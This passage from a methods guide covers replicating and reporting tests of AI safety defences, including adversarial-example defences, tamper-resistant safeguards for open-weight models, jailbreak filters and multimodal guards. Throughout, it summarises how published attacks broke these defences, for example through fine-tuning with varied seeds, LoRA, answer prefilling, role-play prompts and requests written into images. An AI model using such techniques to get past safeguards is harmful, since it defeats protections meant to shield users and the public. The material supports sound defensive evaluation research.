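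Lakens objects that the 33% is arbitrary. The convention also makes small original studies the easiest to refute. With only 20 requests per arm, the original would have had 33% power to detect a fall of about 17 points, and a replication can rule out 17 points more easily than 12. Lakens would rather test against the smallest effect that matters, which he notes the original researchers can sometimes name. Before one psychology replication, the original researchers said they considered an effect of 50 milliseconds or less negligible. A replicator could likewise ask the researchers who proposed a defence what fall in successful attacks would make it worth using.

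The nine successes refute the claim that the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, but they don't settle whether the defence reduces successful attacks. A report on the replication has to state which of these claims the replication tested.

### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre is a defence for image classifiers that cleans up each picture before the classifier labels it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted its paper in 2024. The paper claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 29% to 11%.

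Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that some results made no sense. For instance, accuracy on a set of recorded speech commands rose from about 84% without an attack to about 96% with one. He traced the CIFAR-10 result to the test code, which wrapped the cleaning step in a tool that replaces its gradient with a rough estimate. Testers use this tool on steps without a usable gradient, but Sabre's cleaning step had one, so the wrapper hid information the attack needed. When Carlini deleted the wrapper, accuracy fell to zero.

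According to Carlini, the developers accepted this result but then changed the defence. He published his findings on 6 May 2024 and updated them as new versions of the code appeared.

| Version of Sabre | Carlini's change to the attack | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Removed the wrapper | 0% |
| New step that rounds pixel values | Put a wrapper around the rounding | 0%, on a model that Carlini trained |
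| Different rounding step, late May | Switched off the rounding while searching for attack pictures | 0%, on the developers' model |
| No rounding, 4 June | Reversed the direction of the search | 4% |

The second version did better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded on only 21% of pictures. But turning every pixel black or white, a method published in 2017, had by itself limited attacks to a 13% success rate.

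The last version also failed to reproduce the published result. Carlini ran the supplied evaluation unchanged and measured 100% accuracy under attack, while the paper had reported 93%. The developers told him that this version matched their original experiments, although they had earlier called rounding necessary and said they had left it out of the first release by accident. Such a mismatch shows only that the code did not produce the published number, so the case against Sabre's robustness rests on the attacks.

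Carlini prints a reply from the developers, which responds to his criticisms of the evaluation but not to the four attacks. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture. They wrote that designing an attack against Sabre itself was "outside the scope of the paper". Carlini answered that the term has a standard meaning and that the paper never limited its claim to the attacks it had used. He sent the developers pictures that fooled the last version, and reports that they were unwilling to check them "despite several attempts". The account of these conversations is his, but anyone with the code can test the one-line changes.

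### A mistake in the replicators' own attack

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, gives a classifier several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. It combines predictions from many layers of the network with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. In November 2024, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues evaluated its robustness in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

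Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the official code and ran the original attack, AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks. Accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. Both figures matched those in the developers' repository. (The defence's paper reports somewhat higher figures for larger models, which the developers had not released.) Because the figures matched, they could attribute any further fall in accuracy to the attack.

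| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Standard gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, searching on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the defence's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |

They also tested whether the original attack was strong enough to support any conclusion. They retrained the last layer of the classifier so that every picture had a nearby version with a different label. AutoAttack should then have found such a version every time, but it succeeded in only 60% of cases. A laboratory can run this check on its own defence before publishing.

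The figures come from 100 images and are averages over ten runs of the randomised classifier. The spread between runs was about 2 points, but the choice of images adds more uncertainty, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. That whole range is well below 61.8%, though some robustness seems to remain.

The first version of this evaluation was wrong. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. The total change could therefore reach ten times the limit, which put the attack outside the threat model. Fort, whose defence was under attack, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues thanked him, corrected the bug, revised their claims, and added results from a team that had been evaluating the defence independently. They now save the attacked pictures to disk and test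 them against the original defence with a separate script, so that a mistake in the attack can't also corrupt the check.

### The same attack, run five times

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) examined two defences meant to survive fine-tuning by an attacker, RepNoise and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). RepNoise's results had varied widely between seeds in the BECON comparison. TAR tries to remove knowledge useful for building weapons from a model and to keep an attacker from restoring it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) had presented TAR as the first method to prove robust in its tests.

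Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with its developers' model, code, data and settings. The code presented the attacker's training examples in a fixed order, and with that order they reproduced the published numbers. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five seeds. They also attacked the undefended model five times. The published numbers fell within the range of the new RepNoise results, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

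TAR gave a similar result on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Over five seeds, however, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

These reruns show that one run was poor evidence for a claim about determined attackers, who can fine-tune a model five times and keep the best result. They don't show that either team reported a false number, and a more modest claim, such as "the attack often fails", could still be true. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods may make attacks harder in some cases.

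They then changed the attack slightly. A widely used training program from Hugging Face, with nominally the same settings, broke both defences more reliably than the developers' own programs did. TAR consistently failed when the fine-tuning used a longer warm-up and then a declining learning rate. TAR's developers had also found that it was largely defeated by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. But only 2 of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and their main table gave the average over all 28. This average hid the most important result, because an attacker would pick LoRA.

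Qi and colleagues asked the developers of both defences to confirm that the methods were set up correctly. At the TAR team's request, they used a newer version of its model by default. The older version had scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when questions were in the usual chat format. The newer one did not have this flaw, but it was too cautious with harmless biology questions. If Qi and colleagues had tested only the older version, they would have reported a weakness that the developers had already fixed.

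In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported that attackers can defeat defences of this type without any fine-tuning, for example by writing the opening words of the model's answer. This matters to anyone who plans to release a model, but it would not refute a paper that claimed protection only against fine-tuning, as the RepNoise paper did.

### How closely do rebuilt attacks match their papers?

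Replicators often have to rebuild an attack because its code is missing or no longer runs. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a rebuilt attack is likely to differ from the version in its paper. The team built a system that turns a jailbreak paper into working code, using one language model to plan the program, another to write it and a third to compare it with the plan. They rebuilt 30 attacks this way, 22 with the help of official code and 8 from the paper alone, and tested each under its paper's conditions as far as possible.

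On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average is small mainly because overshoots and undershoots cancel. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and the extremes were 16 points below the published rate and 20 above it. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 5.6 points if two teams tested the same attack, with a true success rate of 50%, on separate sets of 100 requests.

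The procedure also favours high scores. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its paper's result, Fang and colleagues had another program look for the fault and repair it, and they kept the repaired version if it scored at least as high. They did not do the same for attacks that scored too high. This is reasonable for building a collection of strong attacks, but the average can't show whether jailbreak papers overstate their results, because an attack that fell short of an exaggerated published rate could be reworked to score closer to it.

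A team that rebuilds a published attack and finds it a few points weaker against a defence has therefore learned little about the defence. In the invented example, the 14-point gap between 4% and 18% is larger than a typical rebuilding error but within the range that Fang and colleagues saw, so the team would need to rule out its own code as the cause before attributing the gap to the defence.

### Checks to make before publishing

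A replication should start with the authors' code and trained model where they exist. Using them removes the most common excuse for a disagreement, and in Sabre's case the code contained the explanation. If the authors have released only a description, the replicator is testing a new implementation and has to say so.

The next check is to run the original attack on the undefended system. If the paper reports a 24% success rate and the replicator gets 60%, the two teams are using different judges, requests or settings, and their defended results can't be meaningfully compared. A mismatch can also reveal a fault in the original evaluation. The Sabre paper reported that attacks beat ordinary adversarial training on MNIST more than 70% of the time, when the established figure was about 11%. The developers explained that they had used a weaker form of that training, but the comparison still made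 Sabre's advantage look larger than it was.

The replicator should next run the original attack against the defended system. If the result matches the published one, as it did for Zhang and colleagues, the replicator can strengthen the attack and attribute any change in the result to that. If it doesn't match, the replicator should find out why before strengthening the attack. Small samples can easily match by accident, since two runs on separate sets of 50 requests can differ by about 17 points through chance when the true rate is 24%. Using the original requests makes the check much more precise.

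The replicator's attack needs testing too. Someone other than its programmer should confirm that each saved attack obeys the threat model and that each counted success is real.

Last, the replicator should write to the authors before publishing. The letter should include the attacked inputs, the code and the exact version of the defence, and ask whether the set-up is right. Authors can find a bug, as Fort did, or point to a newer model, as the TAR team did. They should not get a veto, and if they don't answer within a few weeks, the replicator can publish and say so. If they answer and disagree, the replicator can print their reply in full so that readers can judge.

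A team can still publish after a failed check, but the failure changes what it can claim. For example, a team that can't match the undefended baseline could report that and the settings it tried, and leave the defence out of the title.

### Wording a failed replication

"The defence does not work" is almost never justified, and "we could not replicate the defence" leaves out what the team tried. These sentences keep to what each kind of test can show:

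| Finding | Wording |
|---|---|
| The code gives another number | "The released code, with its default settings, gave 9 successes in 50. The paper reports 2. We do not know which version produced the published figure." |
| The result depends on the seed | "The published score lies within the range of our five runs. In the worst run, the defended model was about as harmful as the undefended one." |
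| A stronger attack succeeds | "We reproduced the reported accuracy of about 62% under AutoAttack. Our attack, within the same limit on changes, reduces it to about 11%." |
| A rebuilt defence does worse | "Our version of the defence, written from the paper, let through 9 of 50 attacks. We had no access to the authors' code, so the difference may lie in our version." |

For the invented example, a title such as "Attack A succeeds against defence D more than 5% of the time" would be accurate. The abstract should give the model and the type of request. It should also say that the difference between the two samples could be due to chance. Otherwise readers may suspect, without evidence, that the first team misreported its count.

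### Who has to prove what?

One view puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the defence. Zhang and colleagues argue that, after so many defences have failed, a new one without a proof needs "a high degree of evidence", and that its developers should try every attack they can before they claim robustness. The developers know the system best and gain most from the claim. If critics had to refute every defence before anyone could doubt it, untested defences would count as safe because nobody had attacked them yet.

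But replicators can also be wrong. The first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" broke the rules it was meant to follow. Replicators also have an incentive to report failure, since a broken defence makes a better story than a confirmed one. Simonsohn describes an imaginary replicator who excuses too small a test by saying that the original was too small as well. Simonsohn replies that replication is not about justice, and that the original researchers could not have known the size of the effect.

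The fairest rule is that each side should support its own claims. Authors who call a defence robust should report strong adaptive attacks against it. Until they do, the claim is unsupported, whether or not anyone has broken the defence. Replicators who say an attack succeeds should share the attack. This is easy to do, because a saved set of pictures or prompts lets the authors check the result in minutes. Showing that a published number is wrong is harder, since it requires the same code, model and settings, or a sample large enough to exclude the number.

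Once a replicator has shown a valid attack, the burden of proof returns to the authors. They can narrow the claim, find a fault in the attack or change the defence. A changed defence needs a new evaluation, because the results in the original paper are not evidence for it. Carlini broke all four versions of Sabre, but he was entitled to stop after the first.

A failed replication rarely refutes a claim about an average. In 2015, a team of 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the 97 that had originally found a significant effect, only 35 did so again, but about 89 would have been expected to if the published effects had been accurate. Yet the team wrote that it had established none of the effects as true and none as false, because a single study almost never settles such a question. "This defence halves successful attacks" is also a claim about an average, so when two small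 studies disagree about it, the main conclusion is that a larger study is needed.

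## What should the report of a small study contain?

When two small studies of a defence disagree, a third team can combine their results only if both reports explain how the testers got their counts. Several reporting standards exist, but none covers everything a reader needs to judge a small test of a defence, so a laboratory has to take items from each and add a few of its own.

### What the existing standards ask for

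Only the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues deals with defences. They ask developers to state a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works, to run adaptive attacks, and to report every attack setting and how they chose it. Developers should also report accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the defence can reject inputs, they should show how each rejection threshold affects ordinary ones.

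Some items in the report check the attack itself. Developers should plot the attack's success against how much it is allowed to change a picture. The curve has to reach 100% eventually, because an attacker with no limit could swap the picture for another one. If the curve levels off at 60%, the attack is faulty.

Carlini and colleagues also say that if a paper claimed 99% accuracy for an older defence and a later attack reduced this to 80%, comparisons with that defence should report 80%. Their checklist doesn't cover confidence intervals. It doesn't cover judges either, since the photographs used in these tests come with correct labels.

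Statistics get more attention in the checklist that NeurIPS (2026) requires with every paper. Authors answer 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "N/A", add a sentence or two of justification, and publish the answers with the paper. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or similar information, at least for the experiments behind its main claims. Authors should state which sources of variation the bars capture, such as the random starting point of a training run, and how they calculated the bars.

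Authors should also state whether error bars show standard deviations or standard errors. For an attack that succeeds on 24 of 100 requests, the standard deviation of the individual outcomes is about 43 percentage points and the standard error of the rate about 4, so a reader who confuses the two is wrong by a factor of ten. The guidelines also warn against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as the negative rates in the textbook interval for 1 success in 50.

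The NeurIPS checklist still lets authors choose which sources of variation to measure. A team that had trained RepNoise only once could have answered "yes" to the question about error bars by giving an interval over the test questions, although that interval leaves out the large variation between seeds. It could also have answered "no", since NeurIPS accepts needing too much computation as a reason to omit error bars. The checklist has no question about threat models, attacks or judges.

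*REFORMS* (Kapoor et al., 2023) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to produce scientific knowledge, for instance through predictions or measurements. It collects the items in one document so that authors don't forget any. An automatic judge in a test of a defence is a machine learning model used for measurement, so the checklist suits the judge better than it suits the defence.

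Official guidance has concentrated on what models can do, not on how well they resist attack. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and invited comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft distinguishes two sources of variation, the random sampling of answers and the choice of test items, and warns that a standard analysis may miss others, such as the format of the prompt. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each item as well as the totals.

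A separate report, AI 800-3, proposes a more elaborate statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the language models. Using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that the statistical model often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten member governments and institutions include the US, the UK and the EU. It builds on the American draft and adds two useful demands. Evaluators should check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and if they adjust the test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. But the guidance explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of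 results. It also describes as open the question a small laboratory would most like answered, which is whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

### A minimum report

The items in this table are enough for a reader to judge a small test of a defence. The last column gives the closest requirement in the standards above.

| Item | Why readers need it | Closest existing requirement |
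|---|---|---|
| Threat model | It determines which successful attacks would refute the claim. | Carlini and colleagues |
| Attacks and budget | A failed attack means little if the tester stopped early or never adapted it to the defence. | Carlini and colleagues |
| Attempts per goal | More attempts raise the success rate even if nothing else changes. | The AI 800-2 draft, which discusses the number of trials per test item |
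| Judge and its error rates | A defence can change how a model writes, and so how often the judge is wrong. | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which asks for a check against human judgement |
| Counts with denominators | "30%" can mean 3 of 10 or 300 of 1,000, and can refer to requests or to conversations. | The AI 800-2 draft, which suggests results for each item |
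| Interval, and what varies in it | Readers may otherwise assume that it covers every source of error. | NeurIPS |
| Seeds | With one training run, nobody can separate the method from luck. | NeurIPS, as one possible source of variation |
| Variants tried and dropped | The best of ten useless versions will usually look helpful. | NeurIPS, but only the extra computing |
| Excluded runs | A tester who can silently discard runs can discard the unwelcome ones. | NeurIPS, but only the extra computing |
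| Loss of usefulness on harmless inputs | A filter that blocks everything stops every attack. | Carlini and colleagues |
| Model version and test dates | A company can change a hosted model without changing its name. | NeurIPS, for the version |

The entries on extra computing refer to a question about whether the whole project, including any failed runs, used more computing power than the reported experiments. An author could answer "yes, about twice as much" without revealing that the laboratory had tried ten versions of the defence.

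A report on a defence should state how many attacks the defence stopped and how many it let through, and give the judge's error rates for each system separately. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor NeurIPS asks for these details, which matter for defences in particular.

A laboratory that tests for serious harms should also report how harmful the attacks that still succeed are. Researchers at Princeton University argue that averages hide rare but catastrophic failures. A fall from 24 successful attacks to 16 also hides such failures if the 16 include all the most dangerous requests.

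The list fits on about a page. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages, not counting appendices, but requires the paper to make sense without them. The threat model, counts, interval and loss of usefulness therefore belong in the main text, and the rest can go in an appendix.

### The report for the fall from 24 to 16

Here is the minimum report for the running example. All its details are newly invented except the counts and the interval for the fall. The defence is a filter that deletes suspicious passages from a prompt and passes the rest to the model, so it can occasionally turn a failed attack into a successful one.

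| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker wants an answer to a harmful request, can send one message, can't change the system prompt and doesn't know about the filter. |
| Attacks and budget | One fixed template from a published list, with no search and no adaptive attack. |
| Attempts per goal | One with the filter and one without it. |
| Judge | Two people read all 200 replies without knowing which system had produced them. They disagreed at first on 9 and settled these by discussion. |
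| Counts | 24 of 100 requests succeeded without the filter and 16 of 100 with it. 13 succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. |
| Interval | A fall of 8 points (paired 95% interval −0.2 to 16.2). It covers the choice of requests and the variation between replies. |
| Seeds | The filter needs no training. The model gave one reply per request at its default settings, with no fixed seed. |
| Variants | Two other thresholds, which did worse on 40 separate requests. |
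| Excluded runs | One full run, in which a configuration error had left the filter off. It produced 22 successes. |
| Harmless requests | The model refused 6 of 100 without the filter and 11 of 100 with it, a rise of 5 points (paired 95% interval −0.1 to 10.1). |
| Version and dates | Model M, version 2.1, through the provider's interface, 14 and 15 September 2026. |

The excluded run is useful because the filter was off, which effectively made it a second test of the undefended model. Its 22 successes show that the baseline of 24 was not unusually high. A laboratory that deleted the run as a mistake would have lost this evidence.

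The error rate of human readers is unknown because nobody has more reliable labels to compare theirs with. The best substitute is how often the readers disagree with each other. If the laboratory had used an automatic judge, the entry would instead give the judge's true and false positive rates on each system, with their denominators.

The entry on harmless requests matters as much as the main result. The filter seems to stop 8 attacks in 100 but also to cause 5 extra refusals in 100 harmless requests, and neither change is confirmed. An operator whose users send a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one would probably not install it on this evidence.

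### The limitations paragraph

The limitations follow almost directly from the entries:

> We tested one published attack on one model, with one attempt per request, and the attacker did not know about the filter. Our results therefore do not show how the filter would perform against someone who adapts to it or keeps trying. The fall from 24 to 16 is compatible with the filter having no effect. Our interval does not account for errors in judging the replies, and our two readers at first disagreed about nine replies, one more than the net fall of eight. The requests come from a public list and may not resemble what attackers send. The filter may also make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

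Each of these sentences limits a particular claim. A sentence like "Future work should test more models" would be true of almost any study, so it doesn't help readers judge this one. NeurIPS asks authors to discuss the scope of their claims, for example if they tested a method on only a few datasets or with only a few runs.

Authors may worry that reviewers will use such a paragraph against them. NeurIPS says it instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and warns authors that it would be worse if reviewers found a limitation the paper had left out. But the paragraph can't make up for an overstated abstract, because many readers will see only the abstract.

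### Do checklists change what researchers do?

Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to a checklist that language technology conferences introduced in 2020. They found signs that authors reported some details more often afterwards, including summary statistics and training settings, though other changes in the field may explain part of the increase. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also accepted more often. This may be because careful authors write better papers, but it also gives authors a reason to answer "yes" when in doubt.

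The evidence from machine learning papers at security conferences is less encouraging. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski et al., 2023) examined nearly 750 of them from 2013 to 2022. During this period, the conferences set up committees to test the code and data that authors submit. The study found no statistically significant difference in how often authors made code and data available before and after the committees were introduced, but this doesn't prove that the committees had no effect. Material that had passed a committee's test worked more often than other material, though authors who volunteer for a test may have had better code to begin with.

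Neither study measured whether the papers' conclusions became more reliable. The history of adaptive attacks on defences suggests that reporting can improve without the evidence improving. Most of the developers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke had tried an adaptive attack, in line with the guidance, but their attacks were too weak.

Carlini and colleagues foresaw this problem and call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy them all and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. They expect following the list blindly to do more harm than good.

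A checklist is probably most useful before the experiment. Someone who fills it in the night before a deadline can still describe the threat model, but can't recover the number of variants that colleagues tried months earlier or transcripts that nobody saved. They also won't have time to check the judge on both systems, which takes days of reading. If the laboratory fixes its plan in advance, it can use the minimum report as a template, with the results left blank.

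### Releasing code, prompts and replies

Other researchers can check a study much faster if they have its materials. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that attacked the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. They therefore ask developers to release the code and the exact trained model. They also ask for a one-line script that runs the complete defence on an input, because code written for fast evaluation is often hard for outsiders to follow.

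Transcripts can reveal problems that can't be seen in scores. Researchers at Princeton University used a language model to check full records of AI agents in a customer service test. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which couldn't be learned from the final scores. They want the US guidance to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for judging the safety of agents.

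The argument against release is that a working attack also works for the people who download it. How serious this is depends on the material:

| Material | What readers can check with it | Main risk | Sensible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of each numbered request on both systems | Counts, intervals and tests | Almost none, since it contains no prompts | At once |
| Code and settings of the defence | Whether a stronger attack works | Attackers can study it, but the threat model should already assume that they know it | At once |
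| Attack prompts and search code | Whether the attack works and obeys the threat model | Others can use them against systems in service | At once if already public, otherwise after a warning to the provider |
| Replies that the judge counted as successes | Whether the judge was right | Some contain dangerous instructions | To approved researchers |

The item in the first row takes no extra work to report, so it is the one authors usually have the least excuse for omitting. With 100 lines of outcomes, a reader can repeat every calculation for the fall from 24 to 16, including McNemar's test.

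Developers sometimes want to keep part of a defence secret. Carlini and colleagues accept this if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. A filter's fixed list of forbidden phrases probably fails the second, because an attacker can send test prompts and see which passages the filter removes.

*Staged release* means telling the provider of the attacked model first and publishing the attack after an agreed delay. This works best for a hosted model, whose provider can retrain it or add a filter in the meantime. It does less for an open-weight model, because the provider can't update copies people have already downloaded. The provider may be unable to fix the weakness, so the laboratory should set the publication date at the start and not wait for a fix.

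*Restricted release* means giving the material only to people who have a good reason to see it. NeurIPS mentions this as one possible response to harmful uses, and publishing a defence with the attack as another. Its reviewing guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets (NeurIPS, 2026) permit restricted access to a dataset in rare cases, if ethical or public-interest reasons require it and an established, efficient process decides who gets access. Reviewers must be able to obtain the data without a personal request to the lead researcher, so "available from the authors on request" would not be enough.

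In the same guidelines, the rules for code depend on the type of paper. Authors whose main contribution is a software tool must release it when they submit the paper. For analytical work, authors may withhold their code if they justify this, and reviewers then decide whether the paper is detailed enough to assess its claims without the code. A small study of a defence could meet this standard with the minimum report and the table of outcomes.

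Restricting access to an attack also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. Fort found the bug in the attack on his own defence, which shows how useful outside checks can be. A laboratory that withholds details from the public should therefore still give the full attack to the defence's developers and to at least one person who has no stake in the result.

The laboratory that reported the fall from 24 to 16 can release everything except the 40 replies that its readers counted as successes. That includes the template, which comes from a published list, so withholding it would protect nobody. A phishing email among the 40 replies would add little to what criminals already have. But if any reply contained working instructions for a weapon, the laboratory should ask whether approved researchers could check the verdict from an edited version before sharing the original even with them.

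## When is a characterisation study a better paper than a new method?

The laboratory that measured the fall from 24 to 16 built a filter, but its data don't confirm that the filter works. It could report this result fully and still not know what paper to write. One option is a *characterisation study*, which examines when and why existing methods work or fail, without proposing a new one. Whether that makes a better paper than one about the filter depends on what the laboratory can still find out with its remaining time and money.

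### Four uses for an unconfirmed gain

| Choice | When it makes sense | What the laboratory has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more data | A confirmed gain of the expected size would change what somebody does | About 220 fresh requests, or far more if the true gain is smaller |
| Publish the method with a reduced claim | The method has a merit that doesn't depend on the gain | Evidence for that merit |
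| Study when and why such defences work | The results suggest an explanation that makes testable predictions | Tests of those predictions on fresh requests and at least one more model |
| Publish a short note | The laboratory has no explanation and no budget for more tests | The set-up and the outcome of each request |

The laboratory should attack the filter by hand before gathering more data. If the filter fails, a more precise estimate of how it handles one fixed template is worth little. If it withstands the attacks, the laboratory should collect new requests and analyse them separately. Adding 100 new requests to the first 100 and testing the total again would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%.

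A reduced claim works if what remains is still interesting. Suppose the filter runs on a laptop, while rival defences need a second language model. The laboratory could write a paper about how little compute the filter needs and report the 24 and 16 as unconfirmed. But this matters only if the filter also protects, so the laboratory would have to show that the filter stops about as many attacks as its rivals do.

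A characterisation study could start by looking for an explanation in the 18 requests whose outcome changed. Suppose that in most of the 13 stopped attacks the jailbreak was in a separate passage, which the filter deleted, and that the filter had no effect when the jailbreak ran through the whole request. The laboratory could test this by writing new requests of both kinds. If the success rate falls from 50% to 10% on the first kind and stays at 50% on the second, about 42 requests of each kind would be enough to detect the difference between the two effects with 80% power. That takes 168 runs, compared with 438 to confirm an average fall of 8 points. With a good explanation, the laboratory can predict where the effect is large, and a large effect takes fewer runs to detect. The requests have to be new because it is easy to find some pattern in 18 cases.

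A characterisation study deserves a full paper if its explanation passes a test it could have failed, holds on more than one model and would change what other people do. A pattern that appears on only one model may be a quirk of that model. As an example of changing what people do, a developer who learns that deleting passages can't stop a jailbreak that runs through the whole request will not build another filter of that kind.

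A short note is useful mainly because other people can combine it with their own results. If a second laboratory found the same split of 13 attacks stopped and 5 let in, the pooled split of 26 to 10 would give a *p*-value of 0.011 on McNemar's exact test, compared with 0.096 for each laboratory's results alone. Pooling is fair only if laboratories also publish notes on filters that seemed to do nothing.

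### Six defences and the conditions they depend on

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the audit of jailbreak defences whose counts appeared in earlier sections, is a characterisation study. It covers six published defences that screen or change a prompt before the model answers. For each one, the team identified a condition that the defence needs to work, then predicted what the results should look like if jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role play, violated that condition. According to the paper, the team fixed these predictions before inspecting the data.

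| Defence | Condition it needs | Prediction if the condition fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, which changes random characters | Small edits break the attack | The success rate doesn't fall | 15.2% on average, against 13.3% without a defence |
| Erase-and-Check, which deletes text from the end and checks the rest | The attack is in a suffix | Deleting more text makes no difference | 13.2% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% |
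| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | The perplexity test detects almost nothing | No detections in 3,000 records |
| Conversation monitor | Messages look more harmful as the attack proceeds | Alarms are no more common when the attack succeeds | Alarms in 12.1% of successful attacks and 15.1% of other conversations |

The study was worth publishing without a winning method because its explanations also apply to defences not yet built. Any defence that relies on the attack being in a suffix will probably miss a role-play prompt, however well its developers tune it. The team used six models from six suppliers, so the pattern doesn't depend on one company's training. The attacks were static, but a fixed prompt that gets through still shows that a defence can fail.

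Other conclusions in the paper are weaker. It attributes a rise in the attack success rate on one model, Phi-4, from 24% to 38% to the SmoothLLM defence. The *p*-value is about 0.03, which is unremarkable for the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and the team didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The success rate on DeepSeek-r1 also rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. But Erase-and-Check, as the paper describes it, can only block prompts, so it can't make an attack succeed. Something other than the defence must have differed between those runs, and it could have affected Phi-4 as well.

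The perplexity filter raises a similar problem. With the filter, the success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%, although the filter's perplexity test never flagged anything. A second rule in the filter, based on the ratio of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), blocked some prompts. That rule may explain the fall, but its effect can't be separated from variation between runs using only the published totals.

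The monitor's results are also hard to interpret. The conversations in which the attack failed were still attacks, so an alarm in one of them may have been correct. The team ran no multi-message attacks without the monitor, so nobody can tell whether it prevented any. There is strong evidence that the monitor missed most successful jailbreaks, but the paper can't show that it was useless.

### A preprocessor built to measure other defences

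Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built something new in *Blind, Not Weak*, but they call it "the vehicle for the measurement", not a new defence. (They are not the team that attacked "Ensemble everything everywhere".) They study guards for models that accept both pictures and text. A guard that reads only text misses a harmful request written inside an image, and most guards do badly when an attacker rewrites the request as computer code.

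The usual remedy is to translate the input before the guard reads it. In the version Zhang and colleagues built, the protected model transcribes any text in the picture, then restates the request in plain language for the guard. In an optional third step, the guard also checks the transcript, and blocks the request if it flags either the transcript or the restatement.

They tested 100 harmful requests with eleven attacks, and counted a request as broken if any of the eleven succeeded. They also measured how often the system refused harmless requests. These are the results for two of the five guards, protecting the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

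| | WildGuard: harmful requests broken | WildGuard: harmless requests refused | LlamaGuard-3: harmful requests broken | LlamaGuard-3: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89% | 25.8% | 89% | 25.8% |
| Guard alone | 77% | 48.2% | 66% | 29.0% |
| With transcription and restatement | 68% | 62.3% | 78% | 33.2% |
| With the extra check as well | 43% | 83.3% | 49% | 35.5% |

None of the changes that translation produced in the ten combinations of guard and protected model passes the stricter threshold that the team set for its 20 comparisons. Four falls, including the one from 77% to 68% with WildGuard, have *p*-values below 0.05, but translation made matters worse with LlamaGuard-3. A less careful team could have reported the four falls, left out LlamaGuard-3, and published translation as a new method. Eight of the ten changes produced by the extra check pass the threshold,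 and the check increased refusals of harmless requests in all ten combinations.

The paper's main contribution is to explain where the benefit comes from. If transcription helps because it shows the guard something it couldn't see, it should help much less when the guard can already read images. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of image attacks each guard blocked. Transcription raised that share by 69 to 84 percentage points for the four text-only guards, but by only 17 points for the guard that reads images. Rewriting the transcript without decoding it lowered the share for all five guards. The benefit of seeing the text was almost the same on a second protected model, although a control failed there and the team could not separate the effects of rewriting and decoding.

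They then reran the entire comparison of five guards and two protected models twice. Individual success rates moved by up to 8 points on one protected model and 10 on the other, even though the models always output the most likely next word. WildGuard's 9-point fall is therefore about as large as the differences between runs. The changes that the main claims rely on went in the same direction in all three runs, except for one that the paper presents as specific to one model. They also repeated the comparison on 100 new harmful requests, and none of the 32 differences between the old and new requests was significant after correction.

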